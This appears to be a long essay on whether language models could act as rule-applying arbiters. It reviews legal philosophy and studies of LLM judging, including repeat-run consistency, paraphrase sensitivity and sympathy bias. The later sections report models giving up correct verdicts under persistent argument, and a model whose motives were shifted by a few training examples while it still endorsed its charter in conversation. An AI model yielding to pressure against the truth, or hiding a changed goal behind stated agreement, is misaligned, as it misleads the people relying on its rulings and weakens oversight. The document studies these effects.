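The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known reply to Hart, holding that even hard cases have, in principle, a right answer. He thought Hart had left out much of the law, which contains principles as well as rules. In 1889, for example, a New York court relied on a principle to stop a murderer from inheriting under his victim's will, although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Dworkin imagined a judge of superhuman ability, Hercules, who finds the account of the whole legal system that best fits its past decisions and best justifies them morally. For Dworkin, the right answer to a hard case is the one that follows from that account.

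An AI could match much of Hercules's legal knowledge by reading every statute and judgment ever published, but his method also requires a view about which account is morally best. Two judges who both know all the law may differ on that, and Dworkin accepted that a right answer might be impossible to prove to everyone's satisfaction. The right answer may also differ from the founders' answer, because Hercules asks what would put the town's rules in their best light, and the councillors may have had less admirable aims. So even if Dworkin is right, founders who wanted their own wishes followed could not rely on Hercules to do so.

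A more modest reply is that some cases have no right answer and only need a decision. This is also the reasoning behind the central interpreter. Hart gives it some support, since he too pointed to the rule of the road. The reply holds where people care more about having one answer than about which answer it is. In most disputes that reach a court, people care about both. The picnickers and the delivery company want the matter settled, but each also wants to win. Hart also saw a danger in relying on this reply too widely. A legal system can gain certainty by fixing the meaning of its words, but it then settles future questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

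### A thousand objects between a lorry and a toy car

One difficulty remains even if every case has a right answer. Imagine 1,000 objects in a row. The first is a lorry, the last is a hand-sized toy car, and each differs from its neighbour so slightly that nobody would think the difference mattered. A judge must ban the lorry and allow the toy.

Suppose a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every object in the row, banning the lorry and allowing the toy. The first allowed object after the lorry comes directly after a banned one, so at least one of the 999 neighbouring pairs gets different verdicts, despite a difference that looked trivial. No judge, human or artificial, can therefore ban the lorry, allow the toy and ignore every small difference in between.

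Adding a third verdict, "unsure", to avoid the abrupt change from "banned" to "allowed" creates two abrupt changes, one from "banned" to "unsure" and another from "unsure" to "allowed". Adding "unsure whether I'm unsure" creates more. Philosophers call this family of puzzles the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap.

A model could assign probabilities that change smoothly along the row, giving the lorry a 100% chance of a ban, the toy 0%, and each object in between about a tenth of a percentage point less than the one before. This treats neighbours almost alike, but the park keeper needs a verdict, which can't change smoothly. If the software always picks the likelier answer, the verdict still changes abruptly near object 500. If it draws verdicts at random according to the probabilities, about 333 of the 999 neighbouring pairs will differ on any one pass along the row, and the verdicts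 on objects in the middle will change half the time from one pass to the next. Random draws blur the arbitrary line that a fixed cut-off creates, but they make the verdicts unrepeatable, so the cut-off is surely better for an arbiter.

A cut-off gives a definite verdict on each of the 1,000 objects, so the argument doesn't show that definite verdicts are impossible. It shows that invariance can't mean ignoring every difference that looks too small to matter, because some of those differences add up to the difference between a lorry and a toy. It also makes fidelity doubtful near the cut-off. Some philosophers hold that "vehicle" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. If they are right, there is a faithful verdict on object 500, but the arbiter would reach it only by luck. Others think there is no such boundary. The town can avoid the issue by setting a limit in law, such as a ban on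 anything over 20 kilograms. That limit would be just as arbitrary, but people would know about it before they set out.

### Deciding in a limited time

The boundary problem also has a physical version. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, begins with the old story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay. He places the bales at positions 0 and 1 and assumes that the ass's position after a given time depends continuously on where it started. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. By continuity, some starting points in between must leave it still between the bales when time runs out. Lamport concludes that nothing can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded length of time.

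Choosing a default action for undecided cases doesn't help. A driver who resolves to stop at a railway crossing whenever he can't tell if it's safe must still decide whether he can tell. Computer engineers met the same difficulty in circuits called arbiters, which decide which of two states a signal is in. A signal caught in mid-change could leave the circuit at a voltage that some components read as 0 and others as 1. The engineers allowed the circuit a little more time, because the chance that a well-designed circuit still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time.

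This problem hardly affects an arbiter that reads text. A written description consists of separate characters, stored as separate bits, and Lamport explains that ordinary digital steps avoid the problem because no circuit examines a bit while it is changing. A language model with a limit on the length of its answer will always finish. The problem can arise earlier, when a person or device converts what is happening into text. The drone's height above the grass varies continuously, but a camera system has to report either "landed" or "hovering". Even then, allowing a short delay makes the chance of indecision negligible, so this is the least serious of the arguments against AI arbiters.

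### What a definite answer can hide

If a machine can always answer in time, people may stop noticing that the question was open. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a large language model (LLM) giving just one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the arguments through which people usually settle its meaning. They accept that models often have to pick a reading to be useful, but they worry about what is lost when that choice looks like a finding.

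Their clearest example is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline in a garden counted as "landscaping". The American judge Kevin Newsom asked a chatbot about the word's ordinary meaning. It replied that installing such a trampoline could be part of landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer, in both cases without qualification. Landscaping might mean reshaping land to look attractive, maintaining plants and soil, or altering an outdoor space in general, and the dispute was about which of these the policy covered. A judge who chooses among them normally gives reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal.

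Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there was one ordinary meaning for the chatbot to get right, while most critics of its role worry that it may get that meaning wrong. On their view, agreement between models isn't reassuring by itself. They discuss an experiment in which a panel of judge models applied the written principles that the AI company Anthropic uses in training, and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what served humanity's benefit. The experimenters wanted to reduce this disagreement by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take it as a sign that reasonable people would disagree too, and think unanimous models might have been worse, because nobody would have noticed that there was anything to discuss.

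They are right that consensus can mislead, but disagreement among models is also weak evidence of a real dispute, since models also disagree through carelessness. Their complaint is mainly about verdicts given without explanation. An arbiter could rule on the trampoline and set out the readings it rejected, as a good judgment does. One content-moderation system they describe goes further by applying several paraphrases of the same policy to each case and sending the case to human policymakers if the verdicts differ.

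Training data can also hide the fact that a case is open. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) study cases where an intervention has made the true outcome unknowable. For example, if a court refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial, and if the parties settle, nobody learns who would have won. This problem can arise even when the law has a definite answer, because a data set of past outcomes would still record something else.

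Steging and Zbiegień tested how much this matters with fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Panels of seven judges, called Chambers, decide most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 reviews a few. The researchers treated only the Grand Chamber's rulings as the "true" outcomes to predict, which left 191 cases with a known outcome and 5,902 Chamber cases without one. They then compared nine ways of handling the unknown outcomes, each based on an assumption that nobody can verify. These included trusting the Chamber, discarding its cases, copying the ruling in the most similar Grand Chamber case, and counting a violation if even one judge had voted for it.

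The choice changed the models' behaviour considerably. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, models trained in the usual way, with Chamber rulings taken at face value, scored about −5 on Grand Chamber cases and 14 on Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases, weighted to make them more representative, scored 23 on Grand Chamber cases and 1 on Chamber cases. The ranking is weak evidence of which method is better, because the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, scores varied widely between runs, and all the models performed poorly. But the designers of an arbiter that learns from past rulings would have to make a similar choice, and few of the people it judged would know about that choice.

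### Proof for the settled part

Some lawyers and philosophers would rather separate the settled part of the law from the rest and automate that part. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose that a language model translate statutes into a formal programming language. A small, separate program would then check every step of the reasoning. For deadlines, tax calculations and eligibility rules, the checker would prove that the result follows from the formalized rules. For questions such as whether a restriction is proportionate, it would certify only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps connect. People could still dispute the premises, and the system would mark which steps relied on judgment.

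Their system extends Catala, an existing programming language for legislation. A statute typically states a general rule and then exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns its result. If two apply at once, it reports a conflict, and if nothing applies, it reports a gap. If an ambulance fell under two competing exceptions to a park rule written this way, the program would stop and show the town where the drafting had failed, rather than quietly ban or allow the ambulance. Heydari and Leowald also expect the settled part of the law to grow as courts decide more cases and so rank the reasons on each side, although a reason that no court has weighed would still leave the next court free to decide either way.

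This seems the most solid use of machines in the debate, and Catala has already exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits. But the proof takes the formalized rule as given, so a program can be free of conflicts and gaps and still contain a wrong age limit because the model or a programmer misread the statute. Somebody also has to decide which questions are settled enough to formalize, and the row of 1,000 objects suggests that some of those decisions will be doubtful too.

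### Where the two sides part

Few people in this debate deny that a machine could return a definite verdict on every case, and *AGI and Lock-in* concedes with its "mostly" that some of those verdicts would be choices. The disagreement is about how many would be choices, and whether the founders could recognize those choices as theirs. Much of this can be investigated. If an arbiter changes its verdict on the drone when someone rewords the description, the cause is a defect in the arbiter rather than open texture, so it matters how often this happens. When a case really is unforeseen, the verdict could come from the rule's purpose, the founders' examples or a habit left over from training. More capable models and larger panels may agree with one another more often, either because they are converging on the faithful answer or because they share a habit. Even an arbiter that gets all this right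 in its first year would have to keep doing so for decades, as the meanings of the words in its rules and the world they describe change.

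## Whether a verdict holds when nothing relevant has changed

The simplest test of an arbiter is to give it the same case twice. Researchers have also reworded cases, changed facts that should make no difference, and argued with the arbiter after it ruled. At the extremes, one model made no errors in 200 runs and others abandoned most of their verdicts.

### The same case twice

On most commercial services, a model can give different verdicts on the same prompt even at temperature zero, where in theory the verdict should always be the same. This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to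 100 gives 100.8, which rounds up to 101.

Real machines keep more digits, so the differences are tiny. But when two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is ahead, and so change all the reasoning that follows.

This would still be harmless if the order of addition never changed. In September 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued that it changes mainly because of how servers group requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds the same numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the verdict on the drone could depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Many engineers had instead blamed processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the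 researchers pointed out that a typical run of a language model usually contains no step where this could affect the sum (Willison, 2025).

Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem. They send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice can depend on what other users have sent in the same batch.

The lab also published a fix, a set of routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, the small open model Qwen3-8B produced identical output in 1,000 runs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version reduced throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by about 61.5%, and other engineers later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that a single request for a repeatable answer slows down every other request in its batch, by 56%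 in one test. It proposes running the model normally, then checking only the answers that need to be repeatable and redoing them if necessary. It also suggests that these slowdowns may explain why companies use repeatable output mainly for debugging and verification.

A court with a few hundred cases a year could easily use the slower method. *DiFR* notes that the fix works only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay the same. An institution that stored its arbiter's weights would therefore also have to preserve or emulate the original machines. The voting between machines in *AGI and Lock-in* has a similar requirement, since it works only if healthy machines agree.

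Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested the consistency of models' legal judgments using 500 decisions in which a three-judge panel of a US federal appeals court had split two to one. A language model condensed each case into a five-paragraph question, changing the names and giving each side an equally strong argument. The researchers then asked each of three models every question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis. The models had only weighed the arguments differently, for instance on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary.

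These models are now several generations old. The percentages also make them look less consistent than they are, because a single differing answer makes a question count as unstable. A model with a 2% chance on each run of giving an answer that differs from its usual one would do so at least once in 20 runs about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures how often a model's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict, so 50 runs that split 43 to 7 have a flip rate of 14%. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were close to that. About half averaged 2.9%, and the rest averaged 23.6%.

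Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality. When the models scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so most of the comparisons were close. The study also shuffled which answer came first, so some flips reflect a preference for a position rather than chance. At temperature zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other, though the verdicts on one question still split evenly.

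Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps most on the steady questions, which need it least. Three runs were enough to match the 50-run majority on those questions 95% of the time, but even 50 runs were too few for the unsteady ones.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four newer judge models on a single cloud platform, running each comparison ten times at temperature zero. On one set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that its verdict stayed the same on roughly seven in eight comparisons. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause of these changes, and results might differ on other platforms.

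An institution could avoid the problem by having its arbiter rule once and recording the answer. The town would then have one verdict on the drone. But if the model was almost evenly split between verdicts, the server's workload would have affected the outcome more than the rule did.

### The same case in other words

Rewording is a harder test, because even a model that repeats exactly the same arithmetic can give a different verdict when the text changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It used 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model wrote nearly 30,000 altered versions, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) judged them. The four could find the narrator, the other party, both or nobody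 at fault, or decline to give a verdict. Two people checked 100 of the altered versions and agreed that every one kept the core conflict.

Surface edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the original dilemmas would have changed. Depending on the model, 4–13% of unedited dilemmas did not get the same verdict in all three runs. This comparison is essential in any rewording test, because without it ordinary randomness would be mistaken for an effect of the edits.

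Retelling the story in a different voice changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above that level. A neutral first-person version changed 21.3%, and a third-person version 27.3%. It is debatable whether the change of voice is irrelevant. In the original post, one party to a quarrel gives their own account, and a careful judge might discount it. A third-person version presents the same claims as established facts. The models may have been responding to that difference, although 27% seems like a lot of verdicts to change for that reason.

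Verdict changes are harder to justify when only the instructions differ, because the facts of the dilemma stay the same. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unaltered dilemmas, and moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

Verdicts changed most often on dilemmas that an AI model had already answered inconsistently. The researchers' statistical model predicted that an alteration would change the verdict 15–25% of the time when the AI's repeated answers to the original were nearly unanimous, and 35–55% of the time when they were more varied. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. In one of these unstable cases, the narrator had questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine in it. Three of the four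 AI models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

Legal scholars have found the same weakness. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by University of Chicago law professor Eric Posner and independent researcher Shivam Saran, cites work by Choi showing that models are highly sensitive to phrasing. It also cites a team including Tobia, which found that slight variations in wording often produced markedly different answers to legal questions. This weakens the earlier result in which GPT-4o reproduced the spread of opinion among Tobia's participants, because a match under one prompt doesn't guarantee a match under another. Litigants could also exploit this sensitivity. A delivery company, for example, would naturally use whatever phrasing it knew would produce the answer "not a vehicle."

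Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, also checked whether verdicts follow relevant changes. They gave nine models three dilemmas in which an AI agent must act or hold back. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent can answer a question about customer data or just link to the policy. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times.

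At one level of stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action in nearly every run with one paraphrase of a dilemma and in almost none with another, a gap of 99 percentage points. Someone who had tested either wording alone, even 100 times, would have seen consistent answers and concluded that the model had a firm view. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between paraphrases in at least one dilemma.

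The models did much better at adjusting their recommendations to the stakes. Libert and his co-authors measured this by averaging the results across paraphrases at each level, then dividing the net change from the lowest level to the highest by the total movement along the way, with a correction for chance. Suppose a model recommends the more expensive plan 90% of the time at the lowest price, and then 70%, 40%, 20% and 5% as the price rises. The net change and the total movement are both 85 points, so the score is 1. If the rates are 90, 40, 70, 20 and 5, the total movement is 145 points and the score falls to about 0.59. Only five of the 27 model-dilemma pairs scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's pension.

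A model that gives the same answer whatever the facts also scores 1 on this measure, so the researchers added a stricter test. They changed the facts so that everyone affected wanted the same option and everyone in authority allowed it. In the financial dilemma, GPT-5.4 then chose the agreed option every time, although its choices had varied while the question was open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only about 72% of the time. It sometimes still disclosed information even though the legal team had warned of errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead.

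Three dilemmas are a small sample, and the researchers designed each one so that both options were defensible. The results do not settle whether a model has a policy that its reactions to wording obscure, or has no policy beyond those reactions. The difference matters a great deal for a stored arbiter. If it has an underlying policy on drones, averaging its verdicts over many paraphrases would gradually reveal that policy. If it has none, the average would only reflect which paraphrases somebody happened to write.

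### Facts that should not count

The best results for AI judges come from experiments that vary how likeable the parties are. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges heard an appeal by a military leader whom a tribunal had convicted of assisting war crimes. Some read that he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others that he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge also received a precedent that either supported or undermined the conviction.

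When the precedent supported the conviction, 40% of the judges who saw the sympathetic man's case upheld it, compared with all of those who saw the unsympathetic man's. GPT-4o, run 25 times on each version, upheld it 100% of the time for the sympathetic man and 96% for the unsympathetic one. The human figures are imprecise because each group had only about eight judges. Posner and Saran concede that remorse might bear on the man's intent, in which case it was not wholly irrelevant. Still, the judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, and three of the 31 gave reasons that supported the opposite of their own ruling, which GPT-4o never did.

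Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The model still didn't favour the sympathetic man, but its verdicts stopped depending on the precedent, even though the precedent was relevant and sympathy was not. An arbiter's designers might cause the same problem by adding a well-meant reminder to the prompt.

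*Silicon Formalism* repeats a second experiment, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 federal judges using an ordinary case. A woman is severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000 and Nebraska law doesn't, so $500,000 depends on which state's law applies.

The designers varied three things, with two options for each, giving eight conditions. The first is whether the court sits in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, or in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to be the state where both friends lived. The second is whether the accident happens in Kansas between two residents of Nebraska, or in Nebraska between two residents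 of Kansas. The third is whether the passenger or the driver is the more sympathetic person, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer. The first two variables determine the expected answer, and the third should make no difference.

The table combines the two sympathy conditions in each row.

| Court | Place of accident | Home of both friends | Expected law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
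|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, compared with 32 of the 61 judges (52%). Its answers could have varied between runs, because OpenAI doesn't let users lower GPT-5's temperature from 1. It also gave the expected answer every time when Posner and Saran told it that it was part of an experiment. Sympathy didn't affect its answers, but every change in the law did, which would give it a perfect (1, 1) on the two probabilities that Chen and colleagues use. With no errors in 200 runs, its true error rate on these eight texts is probably below 1.5%, but eight versions of one case are little evidence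 of how it would do on other cases.

"Error" here means any departure from the answer the designers expected. That label is fair for the Wyoming version, where 10 of 13 judges followed the rule. But 48 of the 61 judges had the South Dakota version, and Posner and Saran doubt that its standard allows only one outcome. Under the materials, a court may weigh other connections and even consider which state has the better law. A judge who thought a badly injured woman should receive full compensation may have been using discretion that the standard allowed.

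Other judges made clear mistakes. Of the 26 who did not give the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 looked at where the two friends lived later instead of where they lived at the time of the accident. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably do better in a real case. The 52% therefore includes both mistakes and defensible choices, and the gap between people and machine is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Posner himself has doubts about whether courts should want such a literal judge.

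The human figure shows how much the outcome can depend on which judge hears the case. It doesn't measure repeatability, because each judge ruled only once and we don't know whether the same judge would have ruled the same way a month later. A single AI arbiter would remove the variation between judges, but if it misunderstood the law, the error would affect every passenger.

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the friends lived, so it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Its errors came from not following the Wyoming rule it was given, rather than from sympathy or chance. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75% and Llama 4 Scout 50%. None of these models favoured the more sympathetic party, so their errors came from misapplying the law or from a bias against the limit on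 damages.

### Arguing with the judge

All these experiments ended with the verdict. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta gave nine models 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether a machine had written it, and then challenged the models' verdicts.

The researchers first repeated the question, added a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. These trivial changes altered 2–9% of the models' verdicts, in line with the repetition studies. Scripted pushback raised the rate to 25–71%. The researchers then had another language model write each new challenge in response to the conversation so far, for ten rounds. These challenges changed 62–91% of verdicts, depending on the task.

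The paper's second count gives lower figures for the persuader. After ten rounds, 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and 44.5% of ratings on a five-point scale differed from the original. The higher figures may include verdicts that changed and later changed back. On either count, a patient opponent could overturn roughly half of the rulings or more.

A model's consistency under trivial changes did not reliably predict its consistency under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts in the trivial tests, the lowest rate of any model, but 44% under sustained pressure. Results also depended on the form of the answer. A single mild challenge changed 14.0% of yes-or-no verdicts but only 0.5% of ratings, partly because a rating had to move by at least two points to count as a change.

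In the five of six data sets that had an accepted answer, 56–63% of verdict changes under scripted pushback moved away from that answer, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. These figures are roughly what one would expect from judges that give way regardless of who is right. A yes-or-no verdict can move away from the truth only if it was right to begin with, so if a judge starts out right in 65% of cases and then gives way at random, 65% of its changes will be for the worse. The figures therefore needn't mean that falsehoods are especially persuasive, though a litigant with a good case could lose a correct verdict either way.

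The researchers had also chosen difficult, borderline items, which inflates some of the rates. When they tried an ordinary sample from one of the safety data sets, the rates under scripted pushback fell by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the rate under the adaptive persuader hardly changed (70.3% against 69.7%). That check covered only one task, but it suggests that a skilled persuader can overturn clear verdicts as well as doubtful ones. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have resisted better.

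An arbiter that refused to discuss its rulings would avoid this test, but it would also be unable to correct its mistakes. A good judge ought to change a verdict when the losing side appeals and points out something the judge missed. An arbiter therefore needs to yield to good arguments and resist bad ones, and these models mostly failed to tell them apart even where an accepted answer existed. The drone case has no accepted answer, so an observer couldn't easily tell whether the delivery company had changed the verdict through a good argument or through persistence.

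### Clear cases and close ones

Two of these studies tested GPT-5, with very different results. In the car-accident case, it gave the expected answer every time. In *Jagged Judges*, it was the least steady of the nine models and kept an average of 42% of its verdicts across the different kinds of pressure.

Part of the explanation is that nobody argued with the model about the car accident. The Meta researchers also ran it with its written reasoning switched off, which may have weakened it. But the cases were different too. The prompt for the car accident contained a memorandum from each side and the full text of every case and statute they cited. Those materials pointed fairly clearly to one answer, at least in Wyoming. The Meta study used items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and some of them, such as whether a machine wrote a passage, had to be judged from hints of style.

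The chance that rewording flips a verdict depends on how strongly the model leans towards it. Suppose a model leans towards "not allowed" with strength *m*, and each rewording shifts that leaning up or down by a random amount that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The verdict flips when the shift is towards "allowed" and larger than *m*. This happens about 2% of the time if *m* is twice *s*, about 31% of the time if *m* is half of *s*, and half the time if the model has no leaning at all. A model that is equally sensitive to wording throughout could therefore look very consistent on one set of cases and very inconsistent on another.

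The evidence mostly fits this picture. In the Reddit study, alterations changed the verdicts that a model already gave inconsistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's changes at temperature zero came from about an eighth of its comparisons. In the Meta study, the best predictor of which verdicts would change under pressure was how much the nine models had disagreed beforehand.

But closeness can't explain everything. GPT-4.1 got the Wyoming rule wrong every time, and the adaptive persuader did about as well on ordinary items as on difficult ones. In the dilemmas about leaks and pensions, rewording sometimes moved a model from almost never acting to almost always acting, a shift large enough to overturn even a strong leaning.

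Novel cases can be clear. A driverless lorry crossing the lawn would be new to the people who put up the sign, but any sensible judge would ban it. People would seldom need an arbiter for such a case. They would consult one about the drone, where the considerations are more evenly balanced, so the flip rates on contested cases are a better indication of how consistent an arbiter would be in practice than GPT-5's perfect score.

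Human judges also have trouble with close cases. In each of the 500 appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, one of three experienced judges disagreed with the other two, so a different panel might well have ruled the other way. Yagubyan cites earlier studies in which people comparing chatbot answers agreed with one another 81% of the time in one setting and 66% in another. These figures measure agreement between different people, while the flip rates measure how often a model changes its own answer. A direct comparison would require giving the same people the same contested cases several times, with the details reworded, and none of these studies did that.

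Until someone does, an institution could at least test its own arbiter before each ruling by giving it the case in a dozen wordings, written by people with no stake in the outcome. If the verdict on the drone was the same for every wording, the town would have some reason to think it came from the rule and the facts. If the verdict changed, the town would know the case was close for this arbiter, and that whoever wrote the final description would in effect be choosing the verdict.

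## What determines the verdict on a case the rules did not foresee

Suppose the arbiter bans the drone in all twelve wordings. The town's sign doesn't mention drones, so something besides the sign must have contributed to the verdict. It might be the other park rules, earlier rulings on similar objects, an instruction about how to interpret rules, or what the model learned in training. Researchers have varied most of these in experiments while keeping the rule's text the same, and the verdict often changes.

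### Agreement on old cases, disagreement on new ones

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, the familiar kind of examples that developers set aside for testing. Models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can match on familiar data and diverge on unfamiliar data, yet developers often treat them as interchangeable. Models that match on the council's 300 answers could likewise diverge on unfamiliar cases.

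Larger models seem to depend less on this kind of luck. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. Common words and grammatical words converged faster and more reliably than rare words and content-heavy words. This is less reassuring for novel cases, which tend to involve things people have seldom written about.

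Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, deliberately created cases that their models' worked examples did not settle. The models had to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. One model first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 worked examples, in which the charter and profit always favoured the same ship, so an examiner could not have used those examples to tell the models apart. When the researchers gave them new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

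The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. A few cases that separated the two motives had outweighed a large body of documents. Founders could therefore look for cases that distinguish their possible reasons, such as the silent electric cart and the noisy mower. But a few careless answers might also undo what they had explained. In ordinary conversation, the altered charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so talking to it would not have exposed the change.

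A model can give the same answer every time even when a rule is unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. Asking for more programs produced more readings on average. But on 50–73% of the unclear tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically, with no indication that other readings were possible. The arbiter's consistent verdict on the drone could likewise come from a tendency of the model, even if the wording of the sign doesn't settle the case.

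### Rewriting the rule or prescribing how to read it

In an example from *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 plays a robot that operates a lift and must obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. The robot hears that the city is under lockdown because of a deadly virus, then a couple get in and insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety, but later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. Asimov's text doesn't say whether locking people in a lift counts as harm, so the model had to decide.

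To measure how often rules leave such decisions open, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is

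*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

If all five models agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, and a three-to-two split gives about 0.97. An even split, which five models can't produce, would give 1 bit. A single dissenter therefore raises the entropy a lot, and an average of 0.36 could mean that half the cases were unanimous and half had one dissenter.

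For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. Two rules split the five models in over 85% of conversations. One, whose result Gur-Arieh and colleagues discussed, required replies to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The other required them to recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment. Five judges tossing coins would split about 94% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), so these rules gave the models very little guidance. This is probably partly because the rules had no bearing on many of the conversations. A reply that corrects a spreadsheet formula neither recognizes nor denies universal equality, but the models had to answer yes or no.

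He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. The first was to tell the judges how to interpret the rule. The researchers wrote 12 methods based on principles that American courts use. A narrow method stays close to the text, roughly as Holmes did with the airplane, and a broad one follows the rule's purpose, as Fuller preferred. The other ten are more specific. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad method on average, but most read a rule against offending non-Western cultures narrowly. If an institution doesn't choose a method, the model will therefore still apply one, and it may vary from rule to rule.

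On the five rules that divided the panel most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when no method was prescribed. Prescribing one usually reduced it, but how much depended on the rule. Many methods worked for a rule about not making assumptions about the user, while only a few worked for the rule about humanity's benefit.

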